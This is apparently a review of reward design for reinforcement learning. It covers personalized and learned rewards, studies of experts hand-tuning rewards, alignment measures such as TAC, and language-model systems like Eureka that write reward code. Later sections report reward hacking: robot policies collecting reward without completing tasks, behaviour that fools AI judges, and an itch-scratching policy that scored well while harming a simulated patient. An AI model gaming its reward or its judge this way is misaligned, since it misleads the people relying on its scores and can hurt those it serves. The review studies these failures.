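Answering comparisons takes time, so recommender systems usually learn from what users do anyway, and clicks are the standard measure of success. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons why clicks make a poor fixed reward. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't enjoy what they find. In one study of online news, readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In another study, older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones, so the same click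 rate can mean different things for different people.

AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that wags its tail when excited and a cat that does so when angry. A fixed reward for wagging would work for the dog, but it would also reward a system for upsetting the cat.

Interaction-grounded learning works out what a signal means for each user. Suppose a system shows a reader one of ten articles at random, and the reader likes only the one about football. She comments on articles she likes and ignores the rest. The system trains a model to guess which article it showed, given only the reader and her reaction. If she ignored the article, each of the other nine has a probability of about 11%. If she commented, the probability that it was the football article rises from 10% to 100%.

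The system infers a strong feeling when the probability of the article it showed more than doubles. To see why, assume that more than half of random recommendations leave a reader indifferent. By Bayes' rule,

P(article | indifferent) = P(indifferent | article) × P(article) / P(indifferent)

The first term on the right is at most 1 and the denominator is more than 0.5. Indifference therefore can't more than double an article's probability, and any bigger rise must come from a strong feeling.

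A strong reaction may be one of dislike. A version of the method with only two user states, satisfied and unsatisfied, sometimes pursued clearly negative reactions because they were also rare. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third state and used a signal that definitely means displeasure, such as a dislike button. A strong reaction with that signal gets a negative reward, and any other strong reaction gets +1.

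They tested both versions on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The recommender's existing reward was a hand-made combination of signals. In the table, 1 means the same result as the existing reward, and the brackets give 95% confidence ranges.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |
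| Two states | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |

The three-state version roughly tied with the hand-made reward. AIhub reports fewer negative signals, but the table doesn't support this. A tie is still a good result, since engineers had spent years on the hand-made reward, according to AIhub. The three-state version had a much clearer advantage over a reward based only on clicks. In a comparison from a different period, dislikes were 0.92 with the three-state version and 1.31 with the click reward.

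The researchers also simulated news recommendations for the Facebook readers of five American news outlets. A fixed reward for comments, modelled on one Facebook had used, increased dissatisfaction in three of the five groups, while the learned reward gave consistent results for all five. However, the readers' reactions were simulated, and the researchers relied on their own estimates of what each group enjoyed.

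In all these tests, each user reacted only once. The method therefore learned how kinds of user express themselves rather than how each individual does, so the tests are better evidence for group rewards than for fully personal ones. The method also assumes that a user shows satisfaction in the same way for all content, but someone who presses the angry face on a well-reported article about an injustice may be glad to have read it.

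*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) replaced the method's sharp threshold with a gradual slope, because a sharp threshold lets a small error in an estimated probability flip the reward from 0 to 1. It proved that the total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T interactions, so the bound on the average shortfall halves with eight times as many interactions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to conversations with several turns. The extended method reached an average reward of 0.95 out of 1 on restaurant and cinema bookings, though the shortfall shrinks more slowly than in the single-step case.

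### Sharing the cost between users

Training a separate neural network for every user would be expensive. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) divides the reward model into two parts. One part, shared by all users, scores each reply on a short list of features. The other, a *user vector*, holds the weight that one person gives to each feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. This is the cup formula, except that the features are learned from everyone's answers.

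If the vector has eight numbers, the system has to learn only those eight numbers from a new user's answers, rather than a whole network, although the user may still give too few answers to determine them. Park and colleagues also describe a version that groups similar users and learns one reward per group.

The efficiency guarantee requires users whose tastes are varied enough to cover every quality in the shared part. If none of the early users minded spilled coffee, the shared part might contain nothing about tilt, and no setting of a later resident's vector could add it. A new user's reward can be learned efficiently only if that user cares about things the earlier users cared about.

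Personal rewards also give users less reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues note that people who rate things online may give extreme scores to move the overall rating toward their own view. When a user's answers mainly determine their own vector, exaggerating mostly makes their own results worse.

### Choices and considered wishes

Readers who click on articles they dislike are a problem for personal rewards too, because people don't always choose what they would want on reflection. A resident might pick the quick path to avoid seeming frightened, and the fitted b would then be too low. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat such lapses as hidden context, meaning something that affects the choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Shirali and colleagues warn that a policy trained on people's choices may not reflect their interests or values.

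Defenders of learned rewards can reply that many fixed rewards also depend on people's choices, and that a click formula applies the same misreading to everyone. This objection holds for click formulas, but not for a reward that a therapist writes after watching the resident.

A better reply is that researchers can model the gap between what people choose and what they want. Interaction-grounded learning already does this when it treats a click as a clue to satisfaction. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) offers another method. It uses choices among two and three options to recover a person's underlying preferences from how the odds of choosing one option over another change when a third is added. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, those odds wouldn't change.

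Recovering a person's reward function from their choices works only if they choose the way the model assumes. A resident who hides a fear and a resident who likes speed could give the same answers about the cup. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as a therapist noticing that one of them flinches.

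## What it takes to write and tune a reward by hand

A therapist who notices a resident flinch still has to turn that observation into a number. With the cup formula, the therapist raises b and watches the arm again. Most reward functions have more weights, and the people who set them usually work by trial and error. They choose some values, train the machine, watch what it does and adjust the values. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way.

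### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

Booth and colleagues tested how well experts do this in their grid game, where a creature tries to avoid hunger but can't eat while it is thirsty. The creature has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The 30 participants were mostly PhD students, though seven were advanced undergraduates. They had an hour to choose the four numbers, a training algorithm and its settings, and on average they tried about four reward functions. 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, a creature that maximised the reward perfectly would go hungry more often than it had to.

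One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1 |

The order looks sensible, since the best state has the highest number and the worst has the lowest. But a creature that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 on every step without ever eating. To earn more, it has to walk to the food, where each step is worth 1. It can eat until it becomes thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, and then it has to walk back at −0.05 a step. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it has to turn round without eating. A rough calculation compares one such trip with staying at the water:

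| Steps from water to food | Chance of arriving before thirst | Points gained by eating | Points lost by walking while thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 39% | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The trip is worth making when the food is three steps away but not when it is nine, so the best policy in the larger layout is to stay at the water and starve. Many participants made this kind of mistake. In the easier layouts, 83% of the submitted rewards worked, compared with 47% when the food and water were in opposite corners.

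Booth and colleagues asked the participants to think aloud, and 83% described ranking the four states from best to worst and assigning numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run. A modest reward that a machine can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one it collects occasionally. The participants could have avoided this problem, because every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97% of them added hints anyway.

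### Reward overfitting

A reward function is *overfitted* when it works well with the algorithm and settings its designer used for tuning, but badly with others. To measure this, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values, removed the combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, and trained creatures on the remaining 5,196 reward functions. They then changed one setting at a time and ranked the reward functions again by how long the creatures went without hunger.

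One of these settings was the discount γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps ahead keeps 90% of its value, and at γ = 0.8 it keeps 11%. If one reward function did better than another at 0.99, the chance that it also did better at 0.8 was only about 54%. One reward function gave 0.1 in the best state and −1 in every other state. At γ = 0.99, creatures trained with it averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger over all of training, and at γ = 0.8 they averaged between 87,000 and 102,000. Rankings also changed when a different training algorithm was used.

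The experts overfitted too. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had abandoned a reward function that clearly beat their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that averaged 138,092 steps without hunger on one algorithm and submitted one that averaged 1,031. The 68% may overstate how often overfitting does serious harm, because an abandoned reward only had to win by 20,000 steps, or four steps in each 200-step episode, on any one of the three algorithms.

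For the care home, overfitting would make tuning a recurring task. If the manufacturer switched to a better training algorithm, specialists might have to retune all forty arms, even though the residents' preferences hadn't changed.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Similar mistakes appear in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train cars. In 13 of them, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

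For nine of the reward functions, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven gave the crash a higher total reward.

The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but put too little weight on the crash. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If a car crashes on a fraction q of its trips, driving earns 10(1 − q) − 50q on average, which is above zero whenever q is less than one in six. A car that maximised this reward would drive even if it crashed on every seventh trip. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the published rewards. Even under the most cautious one, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

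Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty light, because a car that can't yet drive well may respond to a heavy one by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting light and raising the penalty to its proper value as the car improves. These were also research projects, and one used a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate for adjusting hints that the designer keeps separate from the goal, or when watching the machine changes the designer's view of what the goal should be. Retuning therefore seems justified when a therapist raises b after a resident flinches, because the therapist has learned something about that resident.

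Seven published formulas failed the parked-car test even though anyone could have done it by hand, so we can't assume that someone has checked a formula just because it is readable.

### Why more weights make tuning harder

The care-home arm has one adjustable weight, so a designer who tries five values for each weight needs five trials. The four numbers in the grid world need 5⁴ = 625 trials, and a reward with eight weights needs 5⁸ = 390,625. To judge a combination fully, the designer has to train a machine on it and watch the result. Booth and colleagues needed 3 to 11 minutes to train each of their more advanced agents in the grid world. At that rate, 390,625 training runs would take one computer about two to eight years.

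Only the ratios between weights affect which behaviour is best, so the designer can fix one weight, as the cup formula does. That still leaves 78,125 combinations. The designer also cannot safely tune one weight at a time, because the weights interact. A heavier penalty for spilling might make the arm so slow that the weight on time needs changing too.

A therapist who starts from a good default may need to change only one or two weights. But a designer who starts from scratch can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of weights, and needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement without training a machine each time.

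### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose such a measure, the *trajectory alignment coefficient* (TAC). A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and a program checks how often the reward function puts pairs of examples in the same order. If there are no ties,

TAC = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

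A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. When there are ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X is the number that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties.

Their example uses the same totals as the car above: 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, worth 4 points on average. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a sensible person would probably rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs, and the reward function and the person rank five of them the same way, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

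Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the score. Adding potential-based hints doesn't change it either, provided the examples in each pair start from the same situation. A designer can therefore compare two formulas without worrying about these harmless differences.

The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty game. They chose correctly 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The choices took about 11 minutes on average without the score and under six with it, although the difference in time wasn't statistically significant. These times also exclude the work of ranking the examples. The researchers generated the ranking from the game's own measure of success, but in practice an expert would have to provide it.

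### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In the 2026 study that introduced the Lunar Lander experiments, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights, which is harder than choosing between two finished formulas. All had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. Each watched 15 pairs of landings, saw which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and then tuned the weights to match those preferences. A therapist who tunes a robot for a resident is in much the same position.

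After every change, all participants saw the total reward their formula gave each landing. Six also saw the formula's TAC. The researchers then trained landers on the final formulas and recorded how often they touched down on the pad.

| Saw TAC? | Final TAC | Adjustments | Landing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.68 | 8 | 0 |
| No | 0.61 | 21 | 0 |
| No | 0.24 | 79 | 0 |
| No | 0.41 | 54 | 0 |
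| No | 0.64 | 86 | 0.99 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 19 | 0.60 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 16 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 55 | 0.17 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Yes | 0.81 | 89 | 0.99 |

Average success was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it, and the people who saw the score reported about 30% less mental workload. They still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 in the other group. The difference in success was statistically significant, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because one person accounted for all the success in the group without the score.

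Making more adjustments did not guarantee a better result. One participant succeeded completely after 5 adjustments, while another made 79 and failed completely. A good TAC doesn't guarantee success either. A formula with a score of 0.62 produced perfect landings, and one with 0.68 produced none. The score measures whether a formula ranks existing examples correctly, but training can find behaviour that isn't among those examples, or fail to find good behaviour.

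Some failures came from basic mistakes. Two participants gave a positive weight to the change in distance from the pad, which rewards the lander for flying away from it. Another gave 20 points for crashing and 100 for landing safely. None of these three formulas produced any landings on the pad. A fourth participant rewarded only safe landings, and the lander reached the pad 17% of the time.

### Learning the weights with Soft-TAC

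The expert had already compared 148 pairs of landings, so a program could also learn the weights directly. TAC itself is awkward for this purpose because it counts pairs. A small change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score doesn't move and the program can't tell which way to go. Muslimani and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth curve, in a version they call *Soft-TAC*:

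Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (R₁ − R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two options, and y is 1 if the person chose option 1 and −1 if they chose option 2. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. The program adjusts the weights to minimise 1 − Soft-TAC.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss mainly in how it treats answers that don't fit the current weights. If the weights score the rejected option 5 points above the chosen one, the Bradley–Terry loss for that answer is about 5, and if the gap is 10 points, the loss is about 10. With Soft-TAC and α = 1, the loss is about 2 in both cases. A few careless answers can therefore shift the weights a lot under Bradley–Terry but have little effect under Soft-TAC.

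The researchers proved that wrong answers don't change the best-fitting reward when the curve is very steep. The proof assumes that each question gets the right answer more than half the time and that some available reward fits all the right answers. Their experiments used α = 1, which isn't steep, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them. Playing down answers that don't fit also has a drawback for personal rewards. A resident's fear of spills would produce answers that the cup formula can't explain, and discounting them might hide the sign that a feature is missing.

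On the lunar lander, weights learned with Soft-TAC achieved a success rate of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the usual loss, a difference that could be due to chance. The Soft-TAC weights did about as well as the people who saw TAC and significantly better than those who didn't. This second comparison favours Soft-TAC, which learned from all 148 pairs while the participants saw only 15. The game's standard reward, which its designers wrote by hand, had the highest success rate, 1.00.

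Muslimani and colleagues also used Soft-TAC to teach driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Experts watched recorded races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 comparisons. The program learned only two weights from these comparisons, and the rest of the reward stayed as engineers had written it.

| | Weight on overtaking | Penalty for collisions |
|---|---|---|
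| Standard reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive style | 2.7 | about 0 |
| Timid style | 0 | 2.4 |

The aggressive drivers collided more and left the track more often than the timid ones, but finished in better places. In a separate experiment, a driver learned a fast style from 1,429 comparisons of lap times. The average lap took 271 seconds with Soft-TAC, 276 with the standard reward and 278 with the usual loss.

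These results suggest that it makes sense for engineers to write most of the formula and for a program to fit the few weights that people disagree about. But the experts judged how aggressive a race looked, rather than how they would like to drive. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to tune the same two weights by hand, which might have taken only a few tries.

### Designing for one situation at a time

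Designers can also reduce the labour by dividing the problem. They often find that a change which fixes the robot's behaviour in one room spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each room and a program combines them.

Suppose any b between 0.1 and 0.3 gives a good path in the dining room, and any b between 0.2 and 0.5 gives one in the bedroom. Someone tuning for both rooms at once has to find a value between 0.2 and 0.3, but could stop at 0.15 in the dining room and 0.4 in the bedroom if tuning for one room at a time. The program then treats these two values as evidence, as in inverse reward design, and favours weights under which both choices would have produced good behaviour.

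Ratner and colleagues tested designing a reward for one situation at a time, with 30 online workers on a grid world and 60 on a simulated robot arm. The workers used sliders to set four weights in the arm's reward, for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. On average, this method took 51.4% less time than designing a single reward for all the situations at once. It also led to 69.8% less *regret*, which is the gap between the reward a robot collects and the most it could have collected.

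The method worked best when each situation contained some of the features but not all of them. When every situation contained every feature, it did about as well as ordinary tuning. The time saving was clear with five situations but not with three, seven or nine. Participants saw the movement they were supposed to produce, whereas a therapist would have to decide what a good movement looks like.

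Designers also need to know which situations to test. The participant whose creature starved at the water might have noticed the problem after seeing the food and water in opposite corners. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for such situations. The program keeps a set of possible true rewards that fit the designer's formulas so far, and picks the situation in which the designer's next formula should narrow that set the most.

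They tried it with 14 robotics experts, who designed a driving reward with six features over four rounds. Formulas designed with the program's help led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than formulas designed on random scenes or on the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. The program can only propose scenes that its simulator can produce, so it wouldn't have shown Alice lava unless someone had added lava to the simulator.

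### When the users do it themselves

Two studies give some reason to doubt that only specialists should work on reward functions. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways for people to tell a robot what to do. With a goal, they list the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". With a reward, they give points for taking particular actions when particular facts are true. Most of the participants had never taken a course in AI.

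In the main experiment, 15 people watched videos of robots and wrote instructions that would reproduce the behaviour. They got 47% of the rewards and 18% of the goals right. Many listed facts that were true only partway through the video, such as the robot holding the suitcase. When the researchers changed the videos to show when facts stopped being true, five new participants got 67% of the rewards and 73% of the goals right. Another 15 people read a robot's instructions and chose which of three videos showed what it would do. They were right more than 90% of the time with both methods.

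Participants in the main experiment spent longer on rewards than on goals, an average of 149 seconds compared with 82, and most found goals easier. Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary. The tasks had only six or seven facts, no chance events and no way for the robot to get stuck in a loop. The study therefore excluded the problem that many experts failed to avoid in the grid world, where a creature could collect a modest reward repeatedly. It shows that ordinary users can understand points and scores, but does not show that they can foresee what a machine will do to maximise them.

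*Evaluating Rule-based Programming and Reinforcement Learning for Personalising an Intelligent System* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2019) compared writing instructions with teaching by feedback. The system described a meeting to someone who couldn't see it, and users personalised which details it mentioned. Fifteen people spent 20 minutes writing rules, such as "if more than five people are present, tell me only their names", and 20 minutes answering yes or no when the system asked if they were satisfied with a description.

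Participants reported less mental effort and more satisfaction with the rules than with yes-or-no answers. The answers frustrated them because a description could be partly right, and they had no way to say what was missing. One participant wanted to be told that someone was sitting if that person was silent, but not if they were speaking. One rule can express that preference, but learning it from yes-or-no answers might take many of them. Some participants also changed their minds during training and worried that their answers were inconsistent.

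This supports letting people state what they can put into words, as Guan and colleagues found with requests for "more" or "less" softness. It is weaker evidence against learned personal rewards in general. The system learned about each user without a shared model from earlier users, and it had to choose among 256 combinations of details for each person in the meeting. A researcher also helped participants navigate the rule-writing screen. The rules specified the system's behaviour directly, which is simpler than writing a reward and seeing what behaviour it produces.

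### Costs that nobody has measured

Researchers have seldom measured how much time or money hand tuning takes. Booth and colleagues stopped their participants after an hour, and the Lunar Lander study counted adjustments rather than working time. Ratner and colleagues did measure time, but on small tasks with a known answer. None of these studies estimated the cost of a specialist's time or of the computing power for training. Any such figure would depend on whether a language model drafts the formula and whether each trial takes place in a simulator or on a person's body.

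Direct comparisons between hand-tuned and learned personal rewards are just as rare. The Lunar Lander study comes closest, but it used one expert's preferences on a task with a clear measure of success. A better test for the care home would have a therapist and a program each tune the arm for the same residents, starting from the same default. The researchers would record the hours the therapist and the residents spent, then let each resident choose between the two settings without knowing which was which.

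## Whether language models make written rewards cheap

Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model does most of the trial and error of tuning a reward. If these systems work well, a care home could have a separate reward function for each of its forty residents without paying a specialist to write each one.

### How the loop works

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the process into five stages. A language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short Python programs. A checker may then reject programs that don't run. A standard procedure trains a policy on each remaining candidate, and the system scores each policy's behaviour. Finally, the system selects the best candidate and returns it with a summary of the results to the language model, which writes revised versions.

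*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) introduced the best-known system of this kind. In one round, the language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated arm that had to press a button, and all eight ran. Eureka then trained a policy on each reward for a million steps. The best reward produced a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never pressed it. Eureka kept only the best reward.

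The winning formula added separate terms for reaching, pressing and centring. Eureka gave the language model each term's values over the course of training to help it revise the formula. These values can show where a policy is stuck. If the reaching term rises while the pressing term stays near zero, the arm is probably hovering beside the button. When Ma and colleagues reported only the overall score instead, average performance on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

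All eight rewards came from the same model and description, so a single draft may be poor. The system gets good results largely by testing many drafts.

### Comparison with human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards did better on 83% of the tasks than those written by the researchers who designed them. The training settings favoured the human-written rewards, because the researchers had tuned the settings for their own rewards.

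Eureka also tried 16 candidates in each of five rounds and repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 per task. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four each. Eureka could measure success automatically after every training run, using the same measure as the final comparison, but a care home has no automatic measure of whether a resident feels comfortable.

Eureka did best when it started from a human-written reward, on the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. Language models can have the same weakness. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot and wasn't allowed to revise it. It chose the right quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height), but its formula penalised walking faster than 1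 m/s and overall rewarded the robot for not walking.

### Four choices that help

Many variations on Eureka have followed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 methods in one framework so that researchers can compare them fairly. The paper compares six of them. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other five methods were hard to tell apart.

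The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- including the last four turns of its work in the prompt
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- saving each policy at the point in training when it scored highest on its own reward

They then modified RDA, an existing method in which an AI judge rates images of the robot's behaviour. After trying 24 configurations on four tasks, they settled on a recipe called ERA-U. Another recipe, ERA-S, is the same except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of the judge's rating. Across 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and the order stayed the same when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development.

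A care home's engineers could therefore start with a fairly simple system. Running it for longer would probably help little, because later rounds brought smaller improvements. The researchers think this is because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. Such adjustments wouldn't help the resident who fears spills.

### How often generated rewards fail

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counts two kinds of failure among the rewards that Eureka and a newer method, URDP, generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands.

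| Method | No useful training signal | High reward without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In one task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model wrote a term that rewarded openness. The hands held the scissors slightly open and collected reward without completing the task. In another task, the model rewarded how fast a pot was rising, but this signal was so noisy that the policy learned almost nothing.

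Yang and colleagues argued for a rival method, so they had a reason to look hard for failures. A search can also discard bad candidates if it has a reliable measure of success.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of reward written by a language model: single drafts, and rewards the model revised up to three times after short training runs. The tests used small grid worlds, including one where the machine must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives average success rates.

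| Task | No added hints | Single draft | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The drafts varied widely around the 58.3%, with some working almost perfectly and others hardly at all. One draft gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the machine walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In the lava task, the machine did worse with the generated rewards than with no hints.

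The revision prompt behind the large improvements in the first two rows also contained a list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with three language models on both key tasks, adding the same list and a full description of the simulator to the prompts for single drafts. None of the six differences between single and revised drafts was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Better instructions, which take almost no effort to add, may account for much of the improvement.

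### Scoring well and behaving badly

All these success rates depend on the measure of success being right. To check that measure, two of BIRD's creators watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they would expect.

The raters agreed more about completion than about naturalness. The correlation between their rankings was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. There were only two raters, and both had worked on the project. They both rated only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. By a standard approximation, the true correlation for naturalness could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

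Some of the disagreement may be noise rather than differences in taste. When a rater unknowingly saw the same clip again, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. Raters agreed almost completely about some behaviour. Of 73 naturalness ratings for simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl, 70 were the lowest possible. A fixed reward could reasonably penalise flailing for everyone, but the right distance to keep from a person's face may need to vary from person to person.

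Human ratings of completion correlated well with the benchmark scores on simple arm tasks (0.78), but much less on Assistax's care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26). The raters couldn't always see whether a tool was touching the patient, so the weak correlation on care tasks doesn't prove that the benchmark was wrong.

In a much clearer case, a policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kN of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg, and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate measure of patient preferences, which includes a preferred range of contact force. People had already written this measure and it could catch the problem, but the search wasn't using it.

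An AI judge could watch far more clips than a person, but current judges make mistakes that training can exploit. In the BIRD study, Claude Opus 5 judged low-scoring policies about as well as the human raters did. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. Errors that large make it hard for the judge to tell a good policy from a very good one. *SOLE-R1* (2026) used general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, to reward robots directly. This approach failed mainly because the robots learned behaviour that looked like progress but didn't complete the task.

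Some of these errors come from missing information. The BIRD researchers' judge scored clips in which the camera view hid the outcome, and they discovered this only when people looked at the clips. They recommend giving judges measurements such as speed when images alone aren't enough to judge by. A force reading would have shown the 3 kN press.

### Rewriting the reward for one person

Language models can also revise a reward in response to a person's comments. Ma and colleagues tried this with a simulated humanoid learning to run. A person described what was wrong with its movement, and Eureka used the comments in place of its automatic summary. Most of 20 viewers preferred the resulting run to the one from Eureka's original best reward, although the new run was slightly slower. The viewers hadn't written the comments, so the experiment shows that one person's advice can improve a shared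 reward, but it doesn't test whether the reward suited that person in particular.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *PrefCLM*, tested personal comments with a real robot arm that brought a spoon to the user's mouth. Each of the ten participants first described how the arm should behave. Ten copies of a language model then each wrote a program to score movements. The system combined their scores to predict which of two movements that participant would prefer, and fitted a reward model to thousands of these predictions. The resulting reward is partly written and partly learned, because the reward model was trained on answers that came from written programs but would normally come from the user.

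Participants watched the arm and commented in three sessions, each after about two hours of training. A user might say that the path to the mouth was too direct and should curve more. One copy of the language model might then give more weight to smoothness, and another might add a new term for curvature. The programs then relabelled the old movements, and training continued.

At the end, participants tried three policies without knowing which was which. They rated the policy from *PrefCLM* higher for satisfaction than both the general policy it started from and a policy from a method that used only one language model. The participants were university students and staff with an average age of 24.5, and the spoon carried small spheres instead of food. People who depend on help to eat might judge the arm differently. The study didn't compare *PrefCLM* with a therapist's adjustments or with a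 reward fitted to the participants' own choices.

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and said what they thought of it. A language model turned each person's comments into rules for the robot's speed, its distance and how often it announced what it was doing. One rule might keep the robot at a medium distance by default but further away when it approaches the person's side. These rules control the robot directly, so there is no reward to maximise and no policy to train.

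The researchers compared three ways of collecting preferences.

| Method | Average time | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Spoken or typed comments | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min limit | No, about 41 of 153 |

Participants found commenting much less tiring than pairwise comparisons. But they had to compare every possible pair, and careful selection of pairs would reduce the number of comparisons needed. The questionnaire was quicker than commenting and about as easy, although someone has to write a new one for each robot and task, and it can cover only what the writer has thought of.

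Participants approved of their own rules, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to the comments. Two other experts checked the 42 preferences the language model had inferred and found them all in the final rules. However, nobody saw a robot follow the personalised rules. Shankar and colleagues also included only people who could speak or type, which left out some people with the most severe paralysis.

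### What still costs money and time

Computing is a modest part of the cost for simple simulated tasks. In the BIRD study, a search on Assistax trained 40 policies and took about 7.5 hours on one GPU, the kind of chip used for AI training. At a rental price of $5 an hour, that is about $37.50 per search, or $1,500 to run one search for each of forty residents. The language models also processed an average of about 1.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per search, which would add to the bill. Harder tasks need more computing. Yang and colleagues used eight GPUs for about an hour for each round of revision on their simulated hands.

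These figures leave out the simulator and the robot's sensors. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that writing rewards as code moves much of the difficulty to dividing up the task, choosing features and getting reliable measurements. A language model can add a tilt term to the cup formula in seconds, but the term does nothing if the arm can't sense tilt.

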